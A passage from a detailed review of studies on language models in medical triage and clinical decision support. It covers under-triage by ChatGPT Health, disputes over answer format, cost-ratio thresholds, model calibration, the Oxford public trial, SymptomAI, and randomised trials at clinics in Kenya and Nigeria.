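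Both criticisms are sound. Across all six emergencies, the tool under-triaged in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%, but that figure is no better than 52% as an estimate of how often it would miss a real emergency, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. They also ran the additional cases more than two weeks later, when OpenAI may have changed the model. However, repeating a vignette 16 times does show that an error is not a fluke, and ChatGPT Health had a consistent fault with one serious and common kind of emergency.

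Another reviewer thought that people in a real emergency were more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some people will use the service in emergencies because it is free at all hours and accepts urgent questions. This matters most for illnesses like the asthma attack, where patients may not realise they need an ambulance.

### The dispute over the answer format

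The prompts told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, to use only the information in the message, and to answer even if it would normally ask a question first. According to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continually updates the model.

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) investigated whether the format was responsible. They could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own, including asthma and ketoacidosis. All five models recognised the ketoacidosis as an emergency every time. In one experiment, each model answered the same asthma case 25 times by choosing one of the four letters and 25 times in its own words. The table shows how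 often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Choosing a letter | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The difference is striking for three of the models, but other results in the same paper are mixed. With the original prompts for asthma and ketoacidosis, GPT-5.2 was right all 32 times. Claude Opus 4.6, which had been perfect on the asthma case above, was right seven times out of 16 on asthma and nine out of 16 on ketoacidosis. It did worst when the prompt included reassurance from family or friends. Removing the format instructions from the original prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'.

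Accuracy across all 17 scenarios rose only from 63.6% to 70.1% when the prompts dropped the exam format and were worded as a patient might word them. Two language models, not doctors, classified the level of urgency each free-text answer recommended. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The error rate depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt, so 52% is not the failure rate of medical chatbots in general.

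The fairer format depends on how the model will be used. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home reads the full answer. But a service that books appointments or sends ambulances without a clinician has to turn each answer into a category, so choosing the wrong letter would be a failure even if the accompanying text gave good advice. A system could let the model write its advice first and classify the text afterwards, although the two models that classified answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed on about one answer in 20.

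The format cannot be the whole explanation, because another system did much better on the emergencies in the same 960 prompts. OpenEvidence is a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool under-triaged 12.5% of the emergency presentations, all of them in the versions without laboratory results or other findings. Reassurance from family or friends had no detectable effect on its triage. But it over-triaged 68.0% of the patients who did not need a doctor, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did.

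Newer models also make mistakes on open-ended questions. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues, in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 such questions about breathing and lung problems to three models. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. Of the 50 questions that described patients who needed immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

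Those percentages amount to four, eight and 11 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. All three companies have also released stronger models since. Still, the 50 emergencies are a much broader sample than two scenarios. Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, in separate conversations, and even ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to only 94% of them. This inconsistency matters because a patient usually asks once and acts on the answer.

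### When to send a patient in

The cost ratio, called *k* in the earlier comparison of two triage systems and written *R* here, also determines how likely an emergency must be before a patient should go to hospital. Suppose that the probability of an emergency is *p*, that a needless referral carries a penalty of 1, and that a missed emergency carries a penalty of *R*.

If the system sends in everyone with this probability, a share 1 − *p* of them will not have needed to go, so the average cost is 1 − *p*. If it tells them all to stay at home, a share *p* will have an emergency, so the average cost is *pR*. Sending them in is better when *pR* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as

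*p* > *p*\* = 1/(1 + *R*).

If a missed emergency is as bad as a needless referral (*R* = 1), the threshold *p*\* is 0.5. It falls to 1/6 (0.167) at *R* = 5 and 1/11 (0.091) at *R* = 10. A child with a 12% chance of an emergency should therefore stay at home if *R* is 5 but go to hospital if *R* is 10. Two nurses who agree on that chance could still give the father opposite advice if they use different values of *R*.

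The formula treats every missed emergency as equally bad, but a service might choose a higher *R* for suspected meningitis than for a possible broken wrist, which would give each its own threshold.

### Cost ratios that nobody chose

A model that gives triage advice behaves as though it had a cost ratio, even if nobody has told it to use one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the ChatGPT Health prompts to work out this ratio for six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. A model that mostly refers patients when it gives a probability above 10%, and mostly does not refer the rest, behaves as though *R* were 9.

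The main analysis left out the cases in which physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24–48 hours, leaving 64 emergency prompts and 512 others. On these, the models had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores are less impressive than they look because the 64 emergency prompts all come from the same two scenarios as before. The models scored 0.88 to 0.94 at their highest reasoning setting on a wider set of 1,248 prompts, which included the textbook emergencies and counted the doubtful cases as emergencies.

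Their recommendations differed more than their rankings. ChatGPT Health had detected 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department needlessly. With no instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 detected 94–100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. The weightings implied by their choices ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, depending on the model and the reasoning setting. A hospital that switched to a newer model could therefore start missing more emergencies, or raising more false alarms, without anyone having decided that it should.

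Plain instructions could change how the models weighed missed emergencies against needless referrals. For example, the researchers told the models that missing an emergency was ten times as serious as a needless referral. When given a ratio of five or ten, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, detected roughly 50% more of the emergencies without making more needless referrals. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed most of the requested ratios closely. The Claude models shifted toward the requested ratios but did not reach them, and some smaller models hardly changed when they did not reason first.

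Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. They say it does not explain all of it, because decisions based on GPT-5-mini's own probability estimates would have detected more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same false-alarm rate. They also note that they could not reproduce ChatGPT Health, since the version in the original test is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

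The formula is also hard to use directly because most of the models were poorly calibrated. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% chance of an emergency, the true share may be quite different. Applying a threshold of 0.167 to its figures would then not produce the trade-off that *R* = 5 is supposed to represent. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital have its clinicians review a modest number of local cases and choose the threshold that gives the lowest total cost on those cases. The hospital would need to repeat this if its patients or the model changed.

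### A thousand callers

Suppose 1,000 people contact a service and 20 of them have an emergency. The table compares ChatGPT Health's rates with those of a hypothetical safer setting, which detects 95% of emergencies and has a false-alarm rate of 20%. The last three rows give a weighted total of the mistakes, in which each needless referral counts as 1.

| | 48% detected, 10% false alarms | 95% detected, 20% false alarms |
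|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 10.4 | 1 |
| Needless referrals | 98 | 196 |
| Total cost if *R* = 5 | 150 | 201 |
| Total cost if *R* = 10 | 202 | 206 |
| Total cost if *R* = 50 | 618 | 246 |

The safer setting finds 9.4 more emergencies and makes 98 more needless referrals, so it is better only if *R* is above about 10.4. Emergencies are so rare among the callers that at *R* = 5 the other setting is better, even though it misses half of them. In the set of prompts that Yamin and colleagues used, 11% were emergencies, and with that mix the safer setting would be better whenever *R* was above about 1.7.

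A ratio of 5 is hard to defend when the missed patient may stop breathing, and at a ratio of 50 the safer setting is clearly better. The calculation shows why a service needs to know roughly how many of its callers have emergencies before choosing a setting.

The 10% false-alarm rate may also overstate how often needless emergency referrals would occur at a service whose callers mostly have minor problems. In the ChatGPT Health test, 35 of the 160 answers about patients who needed a doctor within 24–48 hours recommended the emergency department, but none of the 128 answers about patients who could stay at home did. The experiment with GPT-5-mini also showed that detecting more emergencies does not always mean more false alarms.

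### Whether models notice their own mistakes

The claim's third premise is that the model can identify which cases it should pass to a human. The simplest method, asking the model how confident it is, works badly. In their replies to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. The gap seems to have arisen because some vignettes were easier than others. Once the researchers accounted for this, confidence did not predict whether an answer was correct.

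Psychiatric cases give a similar result. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which 15 chatbots each assessed 112 vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies 23 times, each time with high stated confidence. They also reported high confidence in almost all their other assessments, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases for human review would have caught none of these errors and flagged few other cases.

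OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 answers. Declining could serve as escalation if a human were available to take over, but all 65 answers were about patients who needed no care or only a routine appointment, not the emergencies that it under-triaged.

The probabilities that Yamin and colleagues collected look more useful, since they separated emergencies from other cases fairly well. A service could refer every patient whose estimated probability was near the threshold. The service would still miss any emergency that the model had wrongly given a very low probability.

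### Diagnoses from real emergency records

Vignettes usually present a patient more neatly than hospital notes do. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) therefore included a test on the real records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the information available at three points in each patient's visit, and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model, and could almost never tell. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

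| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, where the least information was available. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The records were messier than a vignette. Newer models may do better, since o1 was already old when the results appeared.

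The comparison is small, though. At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients, and the two physicians were right for 42 and 38. The two graders gave the same quality score only 54% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the two physicians as specialists in internal medicine, who do not normally do triage.

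More importantly, the task was diagnosis, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the exact diagnosis often matters less in emergency departments than how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. The ketoacidosis answers show that a model can get the diagnosis right and the urgency wrong. In a separate test on teaching cases, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses doctors must not miss at triage appeared on each list. An earlier version of o1 included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than the physicians included. This test is closer to what triage requires, and its result suggests that the model was about as good as the doctors rather than better.

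### An agent that takes the history and orders tests

A model that reads a finished record does not have to decide what to ask. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, built a program called MIRA that does. MIRA is an agent, meaning a system in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal. It works inside a copy of a hospital's record system and handles each case in steps:

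1. It questions a simulated patient by text. A second language model plays the patient, using only the history that a doctor had recorded for a real one.
2. It requests the findings of a physical examination.
3. It orders blood tests, scans and other investigations, and receives the real patient's results.
4. It names a diagnosis, prescribes treatment and arranges admission.

The researchers took 574 cases from the records of a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 88.9% of cases overall, from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

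The researchers also had doctors do the same job in the same system for 311 of the cases. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these, compared with 78.1% for a group of four board-certified physicians, who had completed their specialist training, and 71.1% for a mixed group of two board-certified physicians and four doctors still in training. The researchers added the all-board-certified group after reviewers of the first draft objected that the mixed group was a poor standard for "human physicians".

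One reviewer also considered the task better suited to a program than to a person, and the details support this. The system offered 246 separate laboratory tests without the usual panels, so anyone who wanted a standard set of blood tests had to pick them out one by one. The board-certified physicians ordered 28.3% of the blood tests that the real patients had received, while MIRA ordered 51.1%. The physicians also requested a physical examination in only 87.8% of cases, compared with 97.1% for MIRA, which is hard to imagine in a real emergency department. Part of MIRA's advantage probably came from using the software more thoroughly, which is useful but does not mean that MIRA is better at interpreting the same facts.

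Every patient in the main test had been admitted to hospital, so a program that admitted everybody would have made no mistakes about admission. Ferber and colleagues therefore prepared another 80 cases of pneumonia and lung clots, in which 38 patients needed admission and 42 could go home. This part of the study comes closest to triage. A modified version of MIRA admitted all 38, along with nine of the other 42, so its errors were all on the cautious side. By the method used earlier for rare cases, this result is still compatible with missing up to about 7.6% of patients who need admission.

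Ferber and colleagues say that medical agents should not currently replace professionals. They expect hospitals to begin with narrower tasks, such as checking a patient's list of medicines, with a physician reviewing the results.

### The work done before the test begins

In all of these tests, someone had written up the patient's situation before the model saw it. The asthma vignette included the fact that the patient had used the inhaler four times, and one version also gave the patient's blood carbon dioxide level and their usual and current lung function. A person wheezing at home might write only "my inhaler isn't working". The telephone nurse in the earlier example spent much of the call turning that kind of remark into facts that a protocol could use.

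Test designers also remove cases that are difficult because information is missing. Xiao and colleagues excluded questions that were too incomplete to support a judgement, and Ferber and colleagues excluded records that lacked crucial information. These exclusions make sense for a test that needs an agreed right answer, but in a real service triage starts with an incomplete message, and a person or system has to ask for more information.

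MIRA did ask questions, but its simulated patient could draw only on what a doctor had chosen to write down. If a child's record did not mention peanuts, asking about them would have revealed nothing. The simulated patient was also unusually reliable, answering reworded questions consistently 99.4% of the time. The records in the study by Brodeur and colleagues were less tidy, but hospital staff had written them after seeing the patient, and written records leave out most of what staff see and hear.

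Researchers disagree about whether written cases make models look better or worse than they would be with real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients leave things out, so a model that fails on a clear vignette is unlikely to do better with them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients also describe symptoms wrongly and stress the wrong ones, but that a model can ask about them in a real conversation. Both arguments are plausible, and they cannot be settled by testing models on vignettes. Such tests also cannot measure whether patients would understand and follow the advice, so researchers at Oxford gave chatbots to members of the public and recorded what people decided to do.

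## Trials with patients and clinicians

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for the Oxford trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Participants read up to two of ten scenarios and imagined that they had fallen ill at home. In one scenario, a university student suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

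Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website.

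### What people did with a chatbot's advice

Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares each model's performance alone with how often it mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one to a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
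| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used them named one in less than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the participants who used models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

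The large fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% was in diagnosis. Triage depends on choosing the right level of care, and on that the models alone averaged only 56.3%, so accuracy had much less room to fall. The scoring may also exaggerate the fall in diagnosis. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, so a longer list had more chances to be correct, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Neither point makes the chatbots look better against the control group, which answered the same questions under the same scoring.

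Part of the loss occurred because participants left out information the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of that information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

More of the loss occurred after the models replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at choosing among the suggestions.

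A service that acted on the model's own assessment, for example by booking the appointment itself, would remove this second loss, since the patient would not have to choose among suggestions. It would not remove the first, and it would also take away the patient's chance to correct the model. In one conversation about a kidney stone, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, and the participant steered it to the right answer.

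Two conversations with GPT-4o show how much its advice can depend on one detail. Both participants had a scenario about bleeding around the brain and described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, though the sudden onset would also have mattered a great deal to a doctor. A doctor would have asked about it, however, and a stiff neck with a severe headache is alarming anyway because it can mean meningitis.

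GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are old models by late-2026 standards, so 34.5% is not an estimate of how people would do with a current chatbot. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. Patients will still not know which of their symptoms matter, and whether a newer model makes up for that depends on the questions it asks them.

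Language models playing patients, as in Ferber and colleagues' test of MIRA, are a poor substitute for real people in a trial. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their scores for each scenario only weakly predicted how often real participants chose the right level of care, and did not predict how often real participants named a relevant condition.

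### Letting the model lead the interview

Researchers at Google tested a later model on people with symptoms of their own. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) put a Gemini-based chatbot into the Fitbit app in the United States, and 13,917 people completed a conversation with it between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the chatbot that differed only in the model's instructions.

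In the user-led version, the model was instructed to keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses. The user decided what to mention, as with an ordinary chatbot. In the other four versions, the model interviewed the user. Two of these followed the questions that medical students learn to ask: where the symptom is, when it began, how severe it is, what it feels like, whether it comes and goes, and what makes it better or worse. The remaining two let the model choose its own questions and controlled only the length of the interview.

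The father whose daughter has a cough might never mention the peanuts if the chatbot waits for him to lead the conversation, but a chatbot required to ask how the cough began gives him a reason to mention them.

The four versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led version, and each of them beat it individually. The versions with the medical students' questions were right 77.5% of the time, and those in which the model chose its own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Getting the model to ask questions at all seems to have mattered more than giving it the list.

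To score the chatbot, Breda and colleagues asked participants, at the end of the conversation or two weeks later, what diagnosis a healthcare provider had given them. Only 1,228 people, or 9%, gave a usable answer. The researchers counted the chatbot as correct if its list of five diagnoses included the reported one. For 517 of these people, two family doctors also read the conversation and each wrote a list. A third doctor compared all three lists without knowing who had written which, and ranked the chatbot's best more than half the time. The chatbot's lists also included the reported diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' lists did.

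Participants may have misreported what their doctor said, and the doctor may have been wrong. Some had seen a doctor before using the chatbot and may have described their illness in the doctor's terms. The comparison is also unfair to the family doctors, who had to work from the chatbot's questions and could not ask their own. Breda and colleagues think this made little difference, since the chatbot also did better on the conversations that doctors rated most informative.

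The study has two bigger limits for triage. The researchers measured diagnosis, not urgency, so a list with meningitis in fifth place counts as correct for a patient who has it. They also scored the chatbot's list rather than what the person decided to do after reading it. Their result should therefore be compared with the 66–73% of conversations in the Oxford trial in which the models mentioned a relevant condition, not the 34.5% of answers in which participants did. The two results are then not so far apart, although the illnesses and the scoring differ too much for a closer comparison.

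### Treating silence as a "no"

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that language models are not yet safe for triage without a clinician because they do not account for information the patient has left out. Eight of the 13 authors list the company Atman Labs as an affiliation, though the article declares no conflict of interest.

Their argument starts from how developers train the models. One stage trains a model to continue text in the most probable way, and another trains it to give replies that people like. Neither, they say, teaches it that missing a catastrophe is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, or that the decisive fact may be one that nobody has mentioned. A model trained this way will treat an unmentioned symptom as absent. They imagine a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache but does not say that it peaked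 within seconds. The model assigns her to routine follow-up without checking how quickly the pain peaked.

A calculation with invented figures shows what this mistake would cost. Suppose that one in 100 people who contact a service about a headache have bleeding around the brain, and that the pain began suddenly in 90% of them and in 10% of everyone else. If a patient says that the pain did not begin suddenly, the probability of a bleed is

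(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%.

If the patient says the headache came on suddenly, the risk is 8.3%. If nobody has raised the subject and patients never volunteer the information, the risk is still 1%, and a model that treats silence as a "no" underestimates it by a factor of nine. In practice, silence is weak evidence against a sudden headache, because some patients would have mentioned one without being asked. If 60% of those who had one would do so, the risk after silence is about 0.5%.

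Suppose also that a missed bleed is as bad as 300 needless referrals. By the formula used earlier, the service should refer anyone whose risk is above 1/301, or 0.33%. That includes a patient who hasn't said how the headache began, so a model that treats silence as "no" will wrongly keep that patient at home. But referring every such patient would be very wasteful when the service can ask how the headache began. Asking 10,000 callers would pick out 1,080 people, including 90 of the 100 with a bleed.

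The main evidence that models behave like this comes from *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026). Auger and Scott, two neurologists at Imperial College London, generated 1,000 consultations between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient, covering 33 causes of headache and facial pain in equal numbers. For each patient, they fixed the diagnosis and 40 clinical facts. A language model then worded the patient's answers in a particular style, such as rambling speech, anxious speech or limited English.

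The simulated doctor asked about all 40 facts in some consultations and as few as eight in others. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and made seven decisions about each patient, including which tests to do and how soon someone should see the patient. The table compares the fullest transcripts with the sparsest.

| | GPT-5.2, all facts | GPT-5.2, 20% of facts | GPT-5-mini, all facts | GPT-5-mini, 20% of facts |
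|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to decide about a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Possible diagnoses listed, on average | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Emergencies sent to routine care or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time when it had all the facts. When it had only a few, it listed no more possibilities and sent far more emergencies to routine care or self-care. Across all levels of completeness, it gave unsafe triage advice to 23.5% of the women and 7.3% of the men who had emergencies.

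The figures for emergencies make the models' behaviour look worse than it was. The models could not ask questions, and they had to choose one of four levels of urgency, with no option to say they needed more information. About a fifth of the transcripts described emergencies, a far higher share than among ordinary people with headaches, so a model that relied on everyday frequencies would do badly. The percentages also seem to be based on only about 42 emergencies at each level of completeness. Auger and Scott say that doctors, unlike the models, become more cautious when they know less, but they did not test doctors on the same transcripts.

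The first row of the table is harder to explain away. On questions about scans and lumbar punctures, the models could answer that it was inappropriate to decide. With four-fifths of the facts missing, GPT-5.2 did so only about one time in seven and GPT-5-mini about one time in 14. When the simulated doctor had covered no more than 40% of the facts, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every case of bleeding around the brain that normally calls for one, including cases where they had listed such a bleed as a possibility. (There were only about 30 bleeds among the 1,000 patients, so this was a handful of cases.)

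### Whether asking questions solves the problem

SymptomAI is evidence against the broader version of the argument. The same kind of model became more accurate when instructed to interview people, so a system trained to predict text can gather information. Sivanathan and colleagues accept the result but describe the interviewing as a policy added to the model rather than something it learned in training. This distinction hardly matters for a service that needs safe triage, since NHS Pathways is also a policy, given to call handlers who have no clinical training.

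Yamin and colleagues found that several models changed their recommendations substantially when told that a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral. This also weakens the argument from training, because the instruction should have had little effect if developers' training methods had left models unable to treat some errors as worse than others.

But SymptomAI does not show that interviewing makes triage safe. Most of its users had everyday illnesses, and nobody measured how often the chatbot failed to recognise an emergency. The researchers scored only conversations with at least ten words from the user, and they removed any that a Gemini model classified as having too little information to support a diagnosis. The people who said least, the group Sivanathan and colleagues worry about, were therefore the most likely to be excluded from the results. Sivanathan and colleagues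 make a similar criticism of other evaluations, including a Google clinic study that admitted only patients whom staff had already judged not to need emergency care.

Asking more questions doesn't always help either. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by up to 11.3%. They want developers to test triage systems on patients who withhold decisive facts, to penalise missed emergencies more heavily than needless referrals, and to check that results with simulated patients predict results with real ones. The last requirement is hard to meet, since results with simulated participants were a poor predictor of results with real ones in the Oxford study.

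A hybrid system offers a partial solution for dangers that doctors already know about. Fixed rules could require the system to ask every headache patient whether the pain began suddenly, and to keep the question open until the patient answers, so that it doesn't rely on the model to detect the missing information.

### Two studies at the same Kenyan clinics

In the other trials, a model advised clinicians who were treating patients. Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. The company first tried decision trees built into its electronic records. Within a year, the share of care that followed national guidelines had risen from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although the company also improved quality in other ways during that time. But the trees covered only some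 common conditions, and clinical officers still made many mistakes when taking histories and making diagnoses.

Penda then built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red one that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can ignore the advice.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. At that rate, the tool would prevent one diagnostic error in about every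 18 visits.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the notes and supplied several of its authors. The physicians did not agree closely on what counted as an error. More importantly, they rated written notes, which the tool was designed to improve. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

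Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a larger follow-up, a cluster-randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who saw them. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

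Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the model (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics, which could help explain the reversal. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the patients in the group with the model but only 9% of the others. Raw totals can mislead if some clinics have sicker patients. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

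The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. They could easily have missed a smaller benefit, but they can rule out a large one with reasonable confidence, at least for GPT-4o in clinics that were already well run.

Clinicians with the model wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, they had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 1.71 times for their treatment plan. But the model made no significant difference to whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment, whether adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, or whether clinicians sent malnourished children to a nutritionist.

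The trial's results may differ from the 2025 study's partly because Penda did more in the 2025 study to get clinicians to use the tool. Managers tracked how often each clinician left a red warning unresolved, and coached those who did so often. Before the coaching began, diagnostic errors were only 6.4% lower with the tool, which could have been chance. In the trial, nobody added incentives to use it. The 2025 study also mainly measured whether the notes described better care, while the trial mainly measured whether patients recovered.

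### Nigerian doctors who saw the same patients

A trial in Nigeria measured how far those two things can differ. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, enrolled 660 patients at two clinics in the city of Kano. A community health worker interviewed each patient and wrote a care plan, then received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic next examined the same patient, without seeing either plan, and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the doctor rated both plans without being told which was the revised one. (An early software fault revealed the order, so the ratings come from the 491 patients who enrolled after the researchers fixed it.)

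The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the model's advice, and said it had helped them provide better care for 95%. But the doctors who had examined the patients found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered that by only about one percentage point, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The revised plans omitted necessary medicines slightly less often but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

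Doctors from a university and a teaching hospital reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients on paper, and found that the share containing an error fell by about 16 percentage points. The clinic doctors' ratings for the same patients showed a drop of less than four points, which was not significant. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the university doctors thought more treatment would do more good. The university doctors had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the clinic doctors had met the patients and may have known better which of them would benefit.

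The results of laboratory tests, which did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans, supported the clinic doctors' view. The researchers tested patients for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections whether or not the health worker had ordered the tests. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They were no better at ordering tests for patients who had one of the three.

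These results make the 16% reduction in Kenya less impressive, since that figure also came from physicians reading notes. They are also relevant to the argument about missing information. Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms recorded by the clinic doctor instead of those recorded by the health worker. The model's advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctor's. Better history-taking alone would not have closed the gap in these clinics.

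### From assistance to substitution

None of the trials in clinics tested a model working alone against a clinician. In Kenya, a clinical officer spoke to the patient, examined them and typed the notes that were given to the model. The officer then decided whether to follow the model's advice, and so could stop bad advice from doing harm, but the patient gained nothing from good advice that the officer ignored.

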